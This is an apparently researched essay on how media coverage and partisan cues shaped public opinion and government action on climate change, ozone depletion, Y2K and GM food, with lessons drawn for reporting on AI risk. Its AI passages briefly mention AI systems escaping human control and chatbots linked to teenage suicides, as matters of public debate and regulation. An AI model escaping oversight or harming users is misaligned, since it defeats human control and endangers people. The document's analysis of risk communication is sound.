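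At times after 2006, more than half of climate stories referred to leading Democrats. References to Republicans declined from 2001, eventually to less than 10 percent of stories. Between 90 and 100 percent of the Democrats' messages supported climate science or climate policy. Republicans' messages were less consistent. Under 20 percent cast doubt on the science during George W. Bush's presidency, while more than 40 percent opposed the science or the policies in Barack Obama's second term.

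These signals matter because most people cannot judge climate science for themselves. *Partisan Cueing and Polarization in Public Opinion About Climate Change* (2021) explains that people use shortcuts instead, and a common one is to follow a party they trust. They can also become suspicious of a position because the opposing party supports it. A Republican who followed the news in 2007 would often have heard about warming from Gore, a former Democratic presidential candidate. Gore appeared in nearly a quarter of network television stories on the subject that year and in more than half of those on Fox News.

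Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, tested whether Democratic messages had made Republicans more sceptical about climate science. They used nearly 200 opinion polls to measure scepticism each quarter from 2001 to 2014 and each year from 1986 to 2014, and compared it with party cues in the news, which they identified by computer. Cues from Democrats predicted scepticism among Republicans, and changes in the cues tended to come before changes in scepticism.

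They also ran a survey experiment with 3,000 Americans recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Reading that Democratic politicians endorsed climate science made Republicans in the experiment report more sceptical attitudes. This doesn't show that such endorsements caused most of the increase in Republican scepticism since the 1990s.

In their essay, Merkley and Stecula go further and call clear Democratic signals the most likely explanation for Republican denial. Their evidence for this is less convincing. Republican voters also hear from their own side through talk radio, churches and friends, which a study of major news outlets would miss. Democrats were in the news partly because they were proposing climate laws, and some Republicans may have objected to the proposed taxes and regulations regardless of who supported them. In Brulle and colleagues'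 analysis, Republicans' votes in Congress were among the strongest influences on concern, so the party's own leaders seem to have mattered too.

Party cues seem to explain climate scepticism among conservatives who follow the news better than a general distrust of science does. Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, compared climate change with evolution, on which scientists also agree. How much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their climate scepticism, but it had no influence on their rejection of evolution. Political leaders argued about climate change far more than about evolution, which could explain the difference. Tesler also found that opinion on warming varied with elite messages over time, between countries and in an experiment.

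### How the same coverage can move parties apart

Carmichael, Brulle and Huxster tested this possibility by building separate indices of concern for Democrats and Republicans. They combined 145 polls from 2001 to 2014 and compared the results with the amount of climate coverage in different outlets. The table shows some of the relationships they found.

| Outlet that increased its climate coverage | Concern among Democrats | Concern among Republicans |
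|---|---|---|
| New York Times | Rose | No clear change |
| Wall Street Journal | No clear change | No clear change |
| ABC, CBS and NBC | No clear change | Rose |
| CNN | No clear change | Rose |
| PBS, the public broadcaster | Rose | Fell |
| Rush Limbaugh's conservative radio show | Rose | Fell |

Two processes could produce these opposite shifts. People may accept a message from an outlet they trust, which would explain why Republicans became less worried when Limbaugh talked more about climate change. They may also react against an outlet they associate with the other side, as Democrats may have done with Limbaugh and Republicans with PBS. The researchers call this a hostile media or boomerang effect. They suggest the results for network television and CNN differed because Republicans saw those outlets as more neutral.

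Large shifts in opinion within each party can nearly cancel out in the national average, so reporting only the average may hide the effect of coverage. Suppose more coverage raises the share of Democrats who are worried by 6 percentage points and lowers the share of Republicans who are worried by 4. If the parties are the same size, concern among their members rises by only 1 point, while the gap between them widens by 10.

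Other explanations could account for some of the pattern. New York Times coverage explained 54 percent of the variation in Democrats' concern, but the newspaper and its readers may both have been responding to Democratic politicians. The Republican index covers whoever calls themselves a Republican at the time, so average concern would fall if people who worried about warming left the party, even if no one became less worried. The researchers did not follow the same people over time, so they could not tell whether Republicans had changed their minds or the party's membership had changed.

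They also had only 54 quarters of usable data, too few to test all the outlets together, so they tested newspapers, network television, cable and radio separately. An apparent effect of one outlet could therefore belong to another that covered the same events. They counted stories without measuring their content. With about ten measures of coverage and two parties, chance alone might well produce one statistically significant result, so the overall pattern is more believable than any single row of the table.

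By contrast, Republicans in Nyhan and colleagues' study moved towards the scientific view after reading an accurate article on climate science, and conservatives in the 27-country experiment corrected their estimates of the scientific consensus at least as much as other participants did. The source of the message may explain the difference, since the texts in both studies reported scientists' findings, whereas the cues that increased scepticism came from Democratic politicians.

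One result does not fit this explanation well. When Nyhan and colleagues gave people an article about the partisan argument over climate change, it did not cancel the gains from the earlier science article. Most participants probably already knew where the parties stood, so they may have learned nothing new from the article. A cue could have a larger effect earlier, when people are still learning which side their party is on.

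This is why the timing of political involvement matters for any emerging risk, including AI. Gallup's figures for Democrats and Republicans were nearly identical in 1989, only a year after Hansen's testimony had put warming on front pages. News coverage had therefore made climate change prominent before the parties' voters divided over it. A reporter who covers a risk at that stage can quote politicians from both parties without searching for a rare dissenter. Once the parties have divided, leaving out the politicians would omit part of the story, but a report on a new scientific finding doesn't need to quote one in the first paragraph.

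### Why effects shrink outside the laboratory

Even a message that works equally well on both parties will have a much smaller effect on the public than on the people in an experiment. We can estimate the effect on the public by multiplying the effect among readers by the share of the public who see the story and the share of the effect that remains when it is measured.

Suppose an article raises support for a regulation by 10 percentage points among people who read it. If 20 percent of the public reads it and 30 percent of the effect lasts, support across the public rises by 10 × 0.20 × 0.30, or 0.6 percentage points. A typical poll of 1,000 people has a margin of error of about 3 points, so it would not detect the change.

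Most articles reach far less than 20 percent of the public. The 26,720 extra page views in King and colleagues' experiment are a more realistic figure for a few articles in small outlets. Even if each view came from a different person, only about one in 9,400 of the roughly 250 million adults in the United States at the time would have seen the articles. If the articles raised support among those readers by 10 points and the effect didn't fade, support across the public would have risen by about a thousandth of a percentage point.

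This calculation could give too high or too low a figure. It leaves out people who hear about a story from someone else, and the volume of discussion in that experiment suggests there can be many of them. It also assumes that everyone would respond as the experiment's participants did. People who choose to read about a risk may already be worried, so their views may change less, and opponents may react against the story. Still, the calculation helps explain why Barabas and Jerit found effects in their surveys but none in the general public when the same facts appeared in the news.

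Repeating a message can increase the share of people who see it at least once. Suppose 5 percent of the public sees any one story. If everyone has the same chance of seeing each story, the share who have seen at least one after *n* stories is 1 − 0.95ⁿ. But audiences overlap, because some people follow the news every day and others avoid it. The last column of the table assumes that half the public never follows the news and the other half has a 10 percent chance of seeing each story.

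| Number of stories | Share reached if everyone has the same chance | Share reached if half never follow the news |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 5 | 23% | 20% |
| 20 | 64% | 44% |
| 60 | 95% | 50% |

The first few stories reach new people at almost the same rate in both cases. After 20 stories the difference is large, and after 60 almost all further stories reach people who have already seen one. A specialist publication that doubles its output may therefore reach very few new people. The same story on local television or a sports website could reach more of them, because it would be seen by people who don't usually follow news about the risk.

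Repetition also matters for people who have already seen the message, because a new story can renew a fading effect. In the first illustration, the national effect was 0.6 points when 30 percent of it remained. If regular coverage preserved 80 percent of the effect and reached 44 percent of the public, support would rise by 10 × 0.44 × 0.80, or about 3.5 points, which a poll might just detect. These numbers are invented, but they show how sustained coverage could change opinion even if a single article had no visible effect.

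Climate data offer some support for the idea that more coverage raises public concern. According to the Columbia Journalism Review, Brulle and colleagues found that concern about climate change was high only while coverage was heavy and political leaders were also talking about how serious the problem was. It fell rapidly when both declined. Because coverage and leaders' statements rose and fell together, we can't tell whether heavy coverage alone would have kept people worried.

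Journalists also need events to report if coverage is to last. For climate change, many of these were speeches, votes and election campaigns, so stories that reminded people of the risk often also showed which party wanted to act on it.

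## How fear, nearness and solutions change the response

Reporters writing a warning from the same facts can stress how terrible the harm could be, describe a victim readers can identify with, or explain what a government could do. Hashim thought climate journalists wrote too little about remedies. Researchers have tested whether such choices matter, first with health warnings and climate messages and more recently with news about AI.

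### Threat and efficacy

Psychologists have studied frightening messages since the 1950s, mostly to learn whether they persuade people to look after their health. In an influential account from 1992, the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed that people judge a warning in two steps. They first judge the threat by how severe the harm is and how likely it is to happen to them. If the threat seems small, they ignore the message, but if it seems serious, they judge efficacy, meaning whether the recommended response works and whether they can carry it out.

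People who feel threatened act to reduce the danger if they feel able to. If they feel helpless, they try to reduce their fear instead, by avoiding the subject, denying the risk or deciding that someone is manipulating them.

| Judgement | Warning about smoking | News story about losing control of AI |
|---|---|---|
| How severe is the harm? | Lung cancer is often fatal | Humanity could die out or lose power |
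| Could it happen to me? | I smoke, so yes | Experts disagree widely |
| Does the remedy work? | Quitting lowers the risk | Nobody has tested the proposed laws against such a system |
| Can I carry it out? | It is hard, but many people do | I can only press my government to act |

The evidence on health warnings is more favourable to fear than this account suggests. *Appealing to Fear* (Tannenbaum et al., 2015) pooled results from 127 papers covering about 27,000 participants. Frightening messages improved attitudes, intentions and behaviour by an average of 0.29 standard deviations, enough to move a person from the middle to about the 61st percentile. The effect was about twice as large when the message also told people they could do something effective. Messages without such a statement still helped on average, and the researchers found no conditions in which fear backfired.

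Peters, Ruiter and Kok (2013), however, found in *Threatening Communication* that a greater threat changed behaviour only when efficacy was high. They included only experiments that varied threat and efficacy separately and measured what people did, and few studies qualified. The two reviews disagree about whether fear works alone, but both support giving people a remedy.

Neither result applies easily to an emerging technical risk. A smoker who quits protects himself even if nobody else quits, whereas one person's support for a climate or AI law makes almost no difference unless many others join in. A frightened reader might therefore tell a pollster that the government should act, which takes no effort, and do nothing more.

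### An alarming message in 63 countries

*Addressing climate change with behavioral science* (Vlasceanu, Doell and colleagues, 2024) compared an alarming message with ten other ways of encouraging climate action, all proposed by researchers around the world. Between July 2022 and July 2023, 59,440 people in 63 countries were randomly assigned to one of the 11 approaches or to a control group that read a passage of literature.

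One approach used "doom and gloom" messages about the consequences of climate change to induce negative emotions. Another made climate change feel closer in place, time and social terms. A third asked participants to write a letter for a child close to them to read in the future, describing what they were doing about climate change. The others included a statement of the scientific consensus, an appeal to work together, and a message that collective action can succeed.

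| Outcome | How the researchers measured it | Best result against the control group |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in climate change | Agreement on a scale from 0 to 100 | 2.3 points, from making climate change feel closer |
| Policy support | Agreement with nine measures, such as carbon taxes, from 0 to 100 | 2.6 points, from the letter |
| Sharing | Willingness to post a fact about meat, dairy and emissions | 12.1 percent, from the alarming message |
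| Effortful action | Pages of a tedious number-checking task, each of which paid for a tree | No approach beat the control group |

The alarming message made people more willing to share, even those who mostly did not believe in climate change. But it reduced the number of trees participants earned, and it lowered policy support among people with low to moderate belief. An outlet that judges its climate stories by shares would therefore favour alarming ones, even if they made doubtful readers less willing to support a climate law.

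Sharing takes a moment, whereas the tree task took time and concentration. Vlasceanu and colleagues suggest that vivid descriptions of the harm may have made planting a few trees seem futile. That would fit Witte's account, because the message raised perceived threat without raising perceived efficacy.

Another possible explanation is that participants got tired of the study. The approaches that reduced tree planting were also the ones that took longest to complete, and the tree task came last. The letter also reduced tree planting, although it was not meant to frighten anyone, which suggests fatigue. After the researchers adjusted for time, five approaches, including the consensus statement, increased tree planting. The alarming message did not, and some negative effects remained. Fatigue therefore probably explains part of the result, but the experiment cannot show how much helplessness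 contributed.

The tree task was also less able to detect encouragement than discouragement. About 53 percent of the control group completed all eight pages, so no message could have made them do more.

Experts could not reliably predict these results. In a linked study of the American participants, behavioural scientists predicted the effects on belief and policy support better than the general public did, but neither group predicted the effects on tree planting more accurately than simple rules such as assuming no effect. This is a reason to be somewhat sceptical of confident advice about which climate message will make people act.

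### Bringing the subject closer

Making climate change feel closer strengthened belief in it more than any other approach, including among people who doubted it. It also raised policy support among people who already believed at least moderately. Reporters can do something similar by covering a flood in a nearby town instead of a projection for 2100. But belief rose by only 2.3 points out of 100, and the approach also reduced tree planting.

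A reporter can also emphasize benefits of a policy that are closer to people's lives, since people might care more about a job or cleaner air than about the global climate. Bernauer and McGrath (2016), in *Simple Reframing Unlikely to Boost Public Support for Climate Policy*, tested this idea in two survey experiments with 1,675 people in total. They justified cutting emissions either by the usual aim of reducing climate risk or by other benefits, such as green jobs and innovation, better health and stronger communities.

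The new justifications barely changed support, and Bernauer and McGrath concluded that advocates might as well keep talking about climate risk. Their samples were large enough to cast doubt on claims that a better message would transform public opinion, but could easily have missed effects as small as those in the 63-country experiment. By 2016, people had heard arguments about climate policy for decades, so one more reason may have added little. A new justification might matter more for a risk people have not yet formed a view on.

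Stories about solutions often tell readers what they can do at home but may not convince them that it will help. *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change* reports a later comparison of climate messages in which telling people their own carbon footprint failed to change their behaviour. The US Environmental Protection Agency promotes footprint calculators, which BP first developed. People who learn from their footprint that their share of the problem is tiny may reasonably conclude that cutting it would achieve little.

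The 63-country experiment's collective-action message is closer to what Hashim wanted. It raised policy support among people with moderate to fairly high belief, though not among firm sceptics. This is modest evidence for including remedies that people pursue together, such as a law. But the message was not a news article, and the experiment didn't test whether adding a remedy to an alarming story would keep the alarm from backfiring.

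### What articles about AI do to readers

News coverage has long presented AI as both promising and dangerous. In *Media Use, Interpersonal Communication, and Attitudes Toward Artificial Intelligence*, Brewer, Bingaman and colleagues (2022) found that 55 percent of AI coverage from March to October 2020 presented AI as a source of social progress. They found that 33 percent presented it as a Pandora's box, meaning something that could run out of control or cause catastrophe. People who followed technology news were more likely to mention each of these ideas when describing AI in their own words.

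A single sentence had little effect on support for AI in an experiment published by Bingaman and colleagues in 2021. Among people who read no argument, 58 percent supported developing AI, compared with 59 percent of those who read that AI could solve many of the world's problems and 55 percent of those who read that it could "spell the end of humanity". Pictures may strengthen the effect of the words. Brewer and colleagues write that support was lowest among people who saw the warning with menacing machines from science fiction, and highest among people who saw the hopeful sentence with friendly robots.

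Full articles had larger effects in an American survey experiment from May 2024, published in Science Communication in 2025. The researchers wrote two mock news articles about AI, each just over 400 words long and covering the same topics. The favourable article described better diagnoses, more efficient work and personalised teaching, while the unfavourable one described errors, surveillance and students who no longer learn to write. The control group read only a short definition of AI. All answers in the table use scales from 1 to 7.

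| Question | Favourable article | Unfavourable article |
|---|---|---|
| Will AI be good for jobs, health care, safety, education and quality of life? | +0.40 | −0.80 |
| Do the benefits outweigh the risks? | +0.24 | −0.67 |
| How important is federal regulation of AI? | No clear change | +0.21 |
| Should scientists understand all the problems before releasing more AI? | No clear change | +0.31 |

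The warning changed opinions more than the promise did, at least with these two texts. But it changed support for regulation only about a quarter as much as it changed expectations about AI. In several experiments, facts about climate change also changed people's beliefs more than their policy views.

Like other survey experiments, this one probably overstates the effect a newspaper article would have. The researchers also removed people who spent less than 30 seconds on either article but did not screen the control group this way, so the people who read an article may have been more attentive than the control group. Each text made several arguments at once, so we can't tell whether jobs, surveillance or robots worried people most. The unfavourable article dealt mostly with everyday harms, so we can learn little from the experiment about how people respond to warnings of extinction.

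### The charge that extinction warnings distract

Some critics think that warnings of extinction do harm by drawing attention away from problems AI is already causing. In May 2023, hundreds of executives, researchers and public figures signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. The Atlantic's *AI Doomerism Is a Decoy* (2023) quotes Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, who said that a "ghost story" was diverting attention from the problems that regulation needed to solve. *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on public debate about extreme risks, quotes a Nature editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

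Critics renewed the charge in September 2026, after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* argues that speculation about AI escaping control helps people avoid thinking about AI that obeys its users. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army reportedly used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza. The Contrarian's *The Other AIs* similarly argues that people who discuss what an AI system might decide to do may spend less time discussing what its makers are choosing to do now.

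This charge is that extinction warnings make the public worry less about present harms, take up space in the news, and use up legislators' time. Each of these claims could be true without the others. For example, readers might still worry about biased hiring software while editors assign fewer reporters to investigate it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested the claim about public worry in three online experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in total. Participants in the first and third experiments were American, and half of those in the second were British. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterwards.

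Each participant in the main treatment groups saw five headlines with short opening texts. One group read only about existential threats from AI, another only about present dangers such as discrimination and misinformation, and another only about benefits. The control group saw no headlines. To keep the style constant, the researchers asked ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the manner of the New York Times.

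The headlines about existential threats made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. The table shows how the same headlines affected people's ratings of immediate harms.

| Rating of immediate harms | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
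| How likely they are (1–10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| How large their impact would be (1–10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Most of these differences are in the opposite direction to what critics predicted. Only the increase of 0.18 was statistically significant after the researchers adjusted for testing many hypotheses. The fall of 0.42, the only sign of distraction, narrowly missed significance, with an adjusted p-value of 0.051 against the usual threshold of 0.05. Hoes and Gilardi report it as a trend that did not recur. The third study's result on the same question has a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points, so a fall as large as the second study's is unlikely.

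Participants also thought AI was more likely to cause immediate harms than catastrophes, whichever headlines they had read. But they rated the impact of both about equally, which is odd if they were imagining a catastrophe that could end humanity. They may have scored both high, or they may not have taken the catastrophe literally.

Hoes is careful to say in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussing long-term risks does not "automatically" make people less alert to present ones. The experiment supports this for a single set of headlines, but it is less informative about months of coverage. People who read about extinction for five minutes did not miss other news, whereas in real life a story about extinction may replace one about biased software. Comparing people who read the extinction headlines with people who read about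 present harms would come closer to that situation than comparing them with people who read nothing.

People can worry about many harms at once, but newspapers have a limited number of reporters and legislatures have limited hearing days. Hoes and Gilardi did not study either institution, and *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that their result leaves open how institutions set agendas, allocate funding and direct regulatory attention.

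There is limited evidence on whether warnings of catastrophe reduce news coverage of present harms. In the American articles from 2022 to 2024 that Allaham and colleagues studied, social, economic and environmental harms appeared more often than system failures and dangerous capabilities, so the warnings had not driven present harms out of the news by then. But we can't tell from the count how many more stories about present harms editors would have published without those warnings, and the data end almost two years before Coxon resigned.

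The warnings could either increase or reduce the attention legislators give to biased or unsafe AI products. The Contrarian criticizes the warnings but welcomes that they got more lawmakers talking seriously about regulation. If a frightening story leads a legislature to create an AI committee, that committee may also examine hiring software. If the legislature has already planned a session on AI, a debate about superintelligence could take time from biased or unsafe products. The charge of distraction is therefore more plausible when the time for AI is already fixed than when the warnings increase it.

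### Whether extinction warnings fail to mobilise people

Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) take extinction seriously, but they argue in *From Catastrophic to Concrete* that extinction warnings don't move the public to act, and that campaigns should start with jobs and children. They expect the pressure from such campaigns to produce broader rules that would also reduce catastrophic risks.

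Two of the four authors work at the Seismic Foundation, which studies how to mobilise the public on AI. The others work at Blue State, a communications agency, and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. They write openly as advocates who want the public to demand action, so they have an interest in finding a campaign that works, but no obvious reason to dismiss extinction, which they consider a real possibility. Organisations planning campaigns about jobs and children would still find this conclusion convenient.

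They give three psychological reasons why the warnings might fail:

- **Avoiding death:** people defend themselves against reminders that they will die.
- **Underestimating growth:** people struggle to grasp exponential change, so rapid progress in AI seems unrealistic.
- **Lack of personal connection:** people engage more easily with things that relate to their own lives.

Each reason has support in other fields, but Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they have no direct experimental evidence for applying them to AI. The first reason also fits badly with two of their own examples, both of which are vivid reminders of death. They say that news of teenagers who died by suicide after using chatbots drew intense public interest, and that *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, mobilised people. They attribute the film's success to people's memories of Hiroshima and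 the Second World War, which supports the third reason but doesn't resolve the problem with the first.

Hoes and Gilardi's participants thought AI more capable of causing a catastrophe after reading about one, which also counts against the idea that people reject the message. A warning can persuade people in this way without making them act, which is mainly what Trippenbach and colleagues want to explain.

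In October 2025, they ran their own test with 1,063 Americans, using 18 messages they had written, three on each of six themes. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four of the messages and chose which would make them most and least likely to take action, such as signing a petition or contacting a representative. Messages about jobs scored highest on average. Those about children also did well, and those about weapons of mass destruction were somewhat behind. Messages about mental health and inequality did worse, and those about existential risk came last.

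This method ranks messages against each other, so the lowest-scoring theme could still motivate many people. It also recorded what people expected to do rather than what they did, which can differ. In the 63-country climate experiment, the message that most increased willingness to share reduced effortful action. Each theme had only three messages, so one badly chosen sentence could lower its score. According to the paper, this happened with mental health, where a message about an AI therapist pulled down the average.

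Participants in their focus groups cared about losing work to AI but rarely connected that fear to politics, and often thought retraining was their own responsibility. In Witte's terms, they saw a threat and a remedy, but the remedy was personal. A story about job losses might therefore lead readers to retrain rather than protest. Reporters who want readers to understand the political choices would have to explain what a government could do about the losses.

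Trippenbach and colleagues also cite the 2023 extinction statement, which they call the most successful effort so far at capturing public and media attention. They find little sign that it increased interest in regulation. Their evidence is a chart of Google searches, in which "AI extinction" peaked when the statement came out and "AI regulation" stayed near zero until news in August 2025 of suicides linked to chatbots.

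The chart supports the first part of the claim better than the second. Google Trends reports searches relative to the highest point in a comparison, not their actual number. The authors included "AI suicide", whose very large peak would have made the lines for the other terms look flatter even if many people were searching for them. Someone who wanted AI companies regulated might also sign a petition without ever searching for "AI regulation". The authors warn that search data are volatile and do not necessarily predict lasting mobilisation.

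The effects of a single article fade quickly, so a lasting movement from one sentence would have been surprising. The statement may also have influenced politicians instead of the public. *Big bang, low bar* reports that officials discussed existential risk in the White House and Downing Street before Britain held an international AI safety summit in November 2023. This does not prove that the statement caused the summit, but the statement could have had an effect despite the lack of searches.

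The last step in the argument is that anger about present harms could produce rules that also protect against catastrophe. Laws prompted by suicides linked to chatbots might require safety tests before release, independent audits and protection for whistleblowers, all of which could apply to more dangerous systems. But Trippenbach and colleagues accept that governments might stop at age limits or parental controls. A minimum age for chatbot users could satisfy worried parents without requiring a developer to test whether its next model could escape human control.

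## How public support becomes government action, or fails to

Governments sometimes deal with a technical risk before most voters have heard of it, and sometimes do little about one that most voters want them to tackle. The four cases below cover this range. The ozone case has two rows because the American ban on most CFC sprays came almost a decade before the international treaty.

| Case | Coverage | Public response | Government action | Did coverage come first? |
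|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ozone: spray cans | Heavy in the US from late 1974 | Americans bought far fewer sprays | US ban on most CFC sprays, 1978 | Yes, but Congress held hearings within months |
| Ozone: the treaty | The Antarctic ozone hole, from 1985 | Moderate concern in the US | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Partly, since talks had already begun |
| Y2K computer fault | Trade press from 1993, general news mostly in 1998 and 1999 | Worry fell as the date approached | Agencies repaired systems and regulators checked companies | Mostly no |
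| Genetically modified food in Europe | Heavy at times from 1996 to 1999 | Support fell | No new crop approvals from 1998 to 2004, then strict labelling | In Britain yes, elsewhere not always |
| Climate change | Since 1988 | Majorities favour action | Treaties and laws that fall short of what majorities say they want | Yes, but action lagged far behind |

### Spray cans and the ozone layer

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, would drift into the upper atmosphere and destroy ozone. At a press conference that September they called for a complete ban, according to UNEP, the UN's environment programme. According to a 1971 estimate, losing 1 percent of the ozone would cause 7,000 extra cases of skin cancer a year.

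The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2007) argues in *Of Montreal and Kyoto* that intense media attention soon led Americans to cut their demand for aerosol sprays by more than half. In the television comedy *All in the Family*, a character called his wife's hair spray a killer. NJIT's *Additional Dates of Interest* records that Johnson Wax, the country's fifth-largest maker of aerosols, announced in June 1975 that it would stop using CFCs. Oregon banned CFC sprays the same month.

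Falling sales of CFC sprays are better evidence of a public response than a poll, because they show a change in behaviour. The United States was also in recession until early 1975, which may explain part of the fall. Whatever the cause, lower sales gave manufacturers less reason to defend the sprays.

Officials acted almost as quickly as the press. *Freon Endangers Ozone Layer, Increases Risk of Skin Cancer, NRDC Charges* (Environmental Law Reporter, 1975) reports that the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, petitioned for a ban in November 1974. *Policy for science for policy* (Pielke and Betsill, 1997) dates the first congressional hearings to December. By June 1975 a federal task force had concluded that agencies should prepare restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. In 1976 the academy supported the hypothesis but advised waiting.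 Regulators proposed a phase-out the next month anyway, and the ban followed in 1978.

Coverage therefore came well before the ban but barely before Congress took an interest. Scientists and campaigners were approaching journalists and officials at the same time, so we can't tell how much Congress was responding to the news.

In most of Europe the public was relatively unconcerned about CFCs, and governments settled for voluntary codes. The contrast with the United States suggests that American public concern mattered. But Britain exported CFCs, and its government listened closely to Imperial Chemical Industries (ICI), one of the largest producers. The government would have had an economic reason to resist a ban even if British voters had cared more.

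### What produced the Montreal Protocol

After the ban, the press largely lost interest in ozone depletion. The political scientist Roger Pielke reports in *Technological Chicken and Regulatory Egg* that the New York Times ran about 20 stories on the subject in 1982. In every other year from 1977 to 1985, ten leading newspapers in four countries ran fewer than that combined. The Reagan administration was sceptical of new restrictions, and in 1982 the academy suggested that the threat was somewhat smaller than scientists had thought.

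However, the earlier wave of concern had left a legal duty in place. The Clean Air Act amendments of 1977 required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to regulate any substance it could reasonably expect to harm the ozone layer and endanger the public. Some members of Congress tried to remove this duty and failed. The Natural Resources Defense Council sued the agency in 1984, and Pielke and Betsill argue that the lawsuit and its settlement brought the United States back into international talks.

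In May 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica had fallen by about 40 percent since 1957. Countries had signed the Vienna Convention, a treaty with only vague commitments, two months earlier, so UNEP and the Centre for Public Impact's *The Montreal Protocol* are both wrong to credit the discovery with producing it. The discovery could have influenced the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, which required a 50 percent cut in CFCs by 1998.

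Historians and policy researchers disagree about how much public opinion contributed to the Montreal Protocol. Sunstein thinks the vividness of the ozone hole played a significant role. Molina later recalled that public action had been far from certain until the hole appeared, according to Science News' *Contrasting the concerns over climate and ozone loss*. Pielke disagrees, citing a poll from the winter of 1987–88 in which Americans ranked ozone depletion fourteenth among 28 environmental problems and fewer than half expressed serious concern. He concludes that countries can act on a problem that is not a public priority.

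Pielke's evidence shows that no mass movement forced the treaty through. It is less useful for judging the effect of news coverage, because his count of stories starts after the first coverage of spray cans and ends just as the ozone hole became known. The poll also came after the treaty, when some people may have thought governments were dealing with the problem.

Sunstein gives most of the credit to costs and benefits. The EPA estimated that the protocol would bring the United States benefits of $3,575 billion, mostly from preventing skin cancer, at a cost of $21 billion. That is about $170 for every dollar spent, and it would have been about $65 even if no other country had joined. These figures depend on forecasts of cancer deaths up to 2165, but Sunstein claims only that officials believed the treaty was a bargain. A similar study by the president's economic advisers helped settle a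 dispute within the Reagan administration.

*Sunstein and the Political Economy of Climate Policy* objects that a country's total costs and benefits are a poor guide to what its government does. A policy can benefit a country enormously and still fail if a well-organised industry bears the cost. In the ozone case, the industry changed its position. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, began to support an international freeze in 1986, although it still told Congress in 1987 that there was no imminent crisis.

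### Why ozone was easier

A few companies made nearly all CFCs. Pieter Winsemius, a former Dutch environment minister, put the number at 38 in a 1988 article, which a reader quotes beneath Pielke's essay. He said they would fit in one room, unlike all the world's utilities and industries that release carbon dioxide.

Regulation would also create a market for substitutes, and American CFC producers may have expected to reach it before their foreign competitors. DuPont had identified a leading substitute in 1976 and patented a way of making it in 1980. The British producer ICI later saw the same opportunity. By 1990 the European Community, which had earlier wanted only a freeze, was pressing for an end to CFCs.

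People could easily picture the harm from ozone loss. In The New Republic's *What the Ozone Scare Can and Can't Teach Us*, the sociologist Riley Dunlap points to computer maps of the ozone hole and the threat of skin cancer. Consumers also had to change little, since they could buy a different deodorant. EBSCO, a reference publisher, reports that the heads of the agencies behind the American ban praised it partly for sparing consumers hardship.

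We can't tell from one case exactly how much each advantage mattered, but the availability of substitutes probably explains much of why regulators restricted some uses of CFCs before others. In the 1970s they banned the chemicals in most spray cans, where substitutes were available, and left refrigeration and other essential uses for later, although the chemicals and the danger were the same. A vivid image may speed up action that is already affordable, but the ozone case is weak evidence that it can overcome high costs.

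### How institutions fixed Y2K without a public campaign

Many older computer programs stored years as two digits, so they might read 2000 as 1900 and miscalculate interest or a patient's age. The US Social Security Administration, which pays pensions, started repairing its programs in 1989. The best-known early warning, Peter de Jager's "Doomsday 2000", appeared in 1993 in Computerworld, a trade magazine for computing professionals.

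General news outlets covered the Y2K bug most heavily in 1998 and 1999, when many organisations were well into their repairs. President Clinton created a council to coordinate the work in February 1998, and federal agencies eventually spent more than $8 billion. Gallup polls found fewer Americans expecting major problems as the date approached, so rising public alarm can't explain the effort.

Organisations had their own reasons to act on Y2K. A bank whose systems failed would lose its own money, and its managers knew exactly when the danger would come. Its programmers could fix the fault without waiting for a treaty, and regulators asked for proof of progress. A company that cuts its carbon emissions, by contrast, pays the whole cost and receives a tiny share of the benefit. News coverage may still have helped with Y2K by alerting executives, but a trade magazine could be more useful for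 that than a television network.

The Year 2000 computer bug caused few serious failures, and people still disagree about why. Italy and South Korea prepared later and spent less than the United States but also avoided disaster, which suggests that some of the spending was unnecessary. However, they used much of the same software, which suppliers had already repaired. Some of the remaining faults did harm. One led a British hospital laboratory to give more than 150 pregnant women wrong estimates of their risk of having a baby with Down's syndrome.

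When no disaster happened, the warnings looked foolish to many people. Anyone who reports on an emerging risk faces this problem, because if prevention works, the disaster that would have been the best evidence of the need for it never happens.

### Genetically modified food in Europe

In 1996 two British supermarket chains began selling clearly labelled purée made from genetically modified (GM) tomatoes, and it sold well. That March, after years of saying beef was safe, the British government admitted that the cattle disease BSE had probably infected people. In the autumn, American exporters shipped GM soya to Europe mixed with ordinary soya, so shoppers could not tell which foods contained it.

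The largest wave of British coverage of GM food came in February 1999 and concerned Árpád Pusztai, a biochemist who had said on television the previous summer that GM potatoes had stunted the growth of rats. Some newspapers campaigned against "Frankenstein food". The Royal Society, Britain's national academy of sciences, reviewed the research and concluded that it was too flawed to support the claim. By then, supermarkets were removing GM ingredients from their own brands. In June 1999, five European Union countries said they would block new approvals until there were stricter rules.

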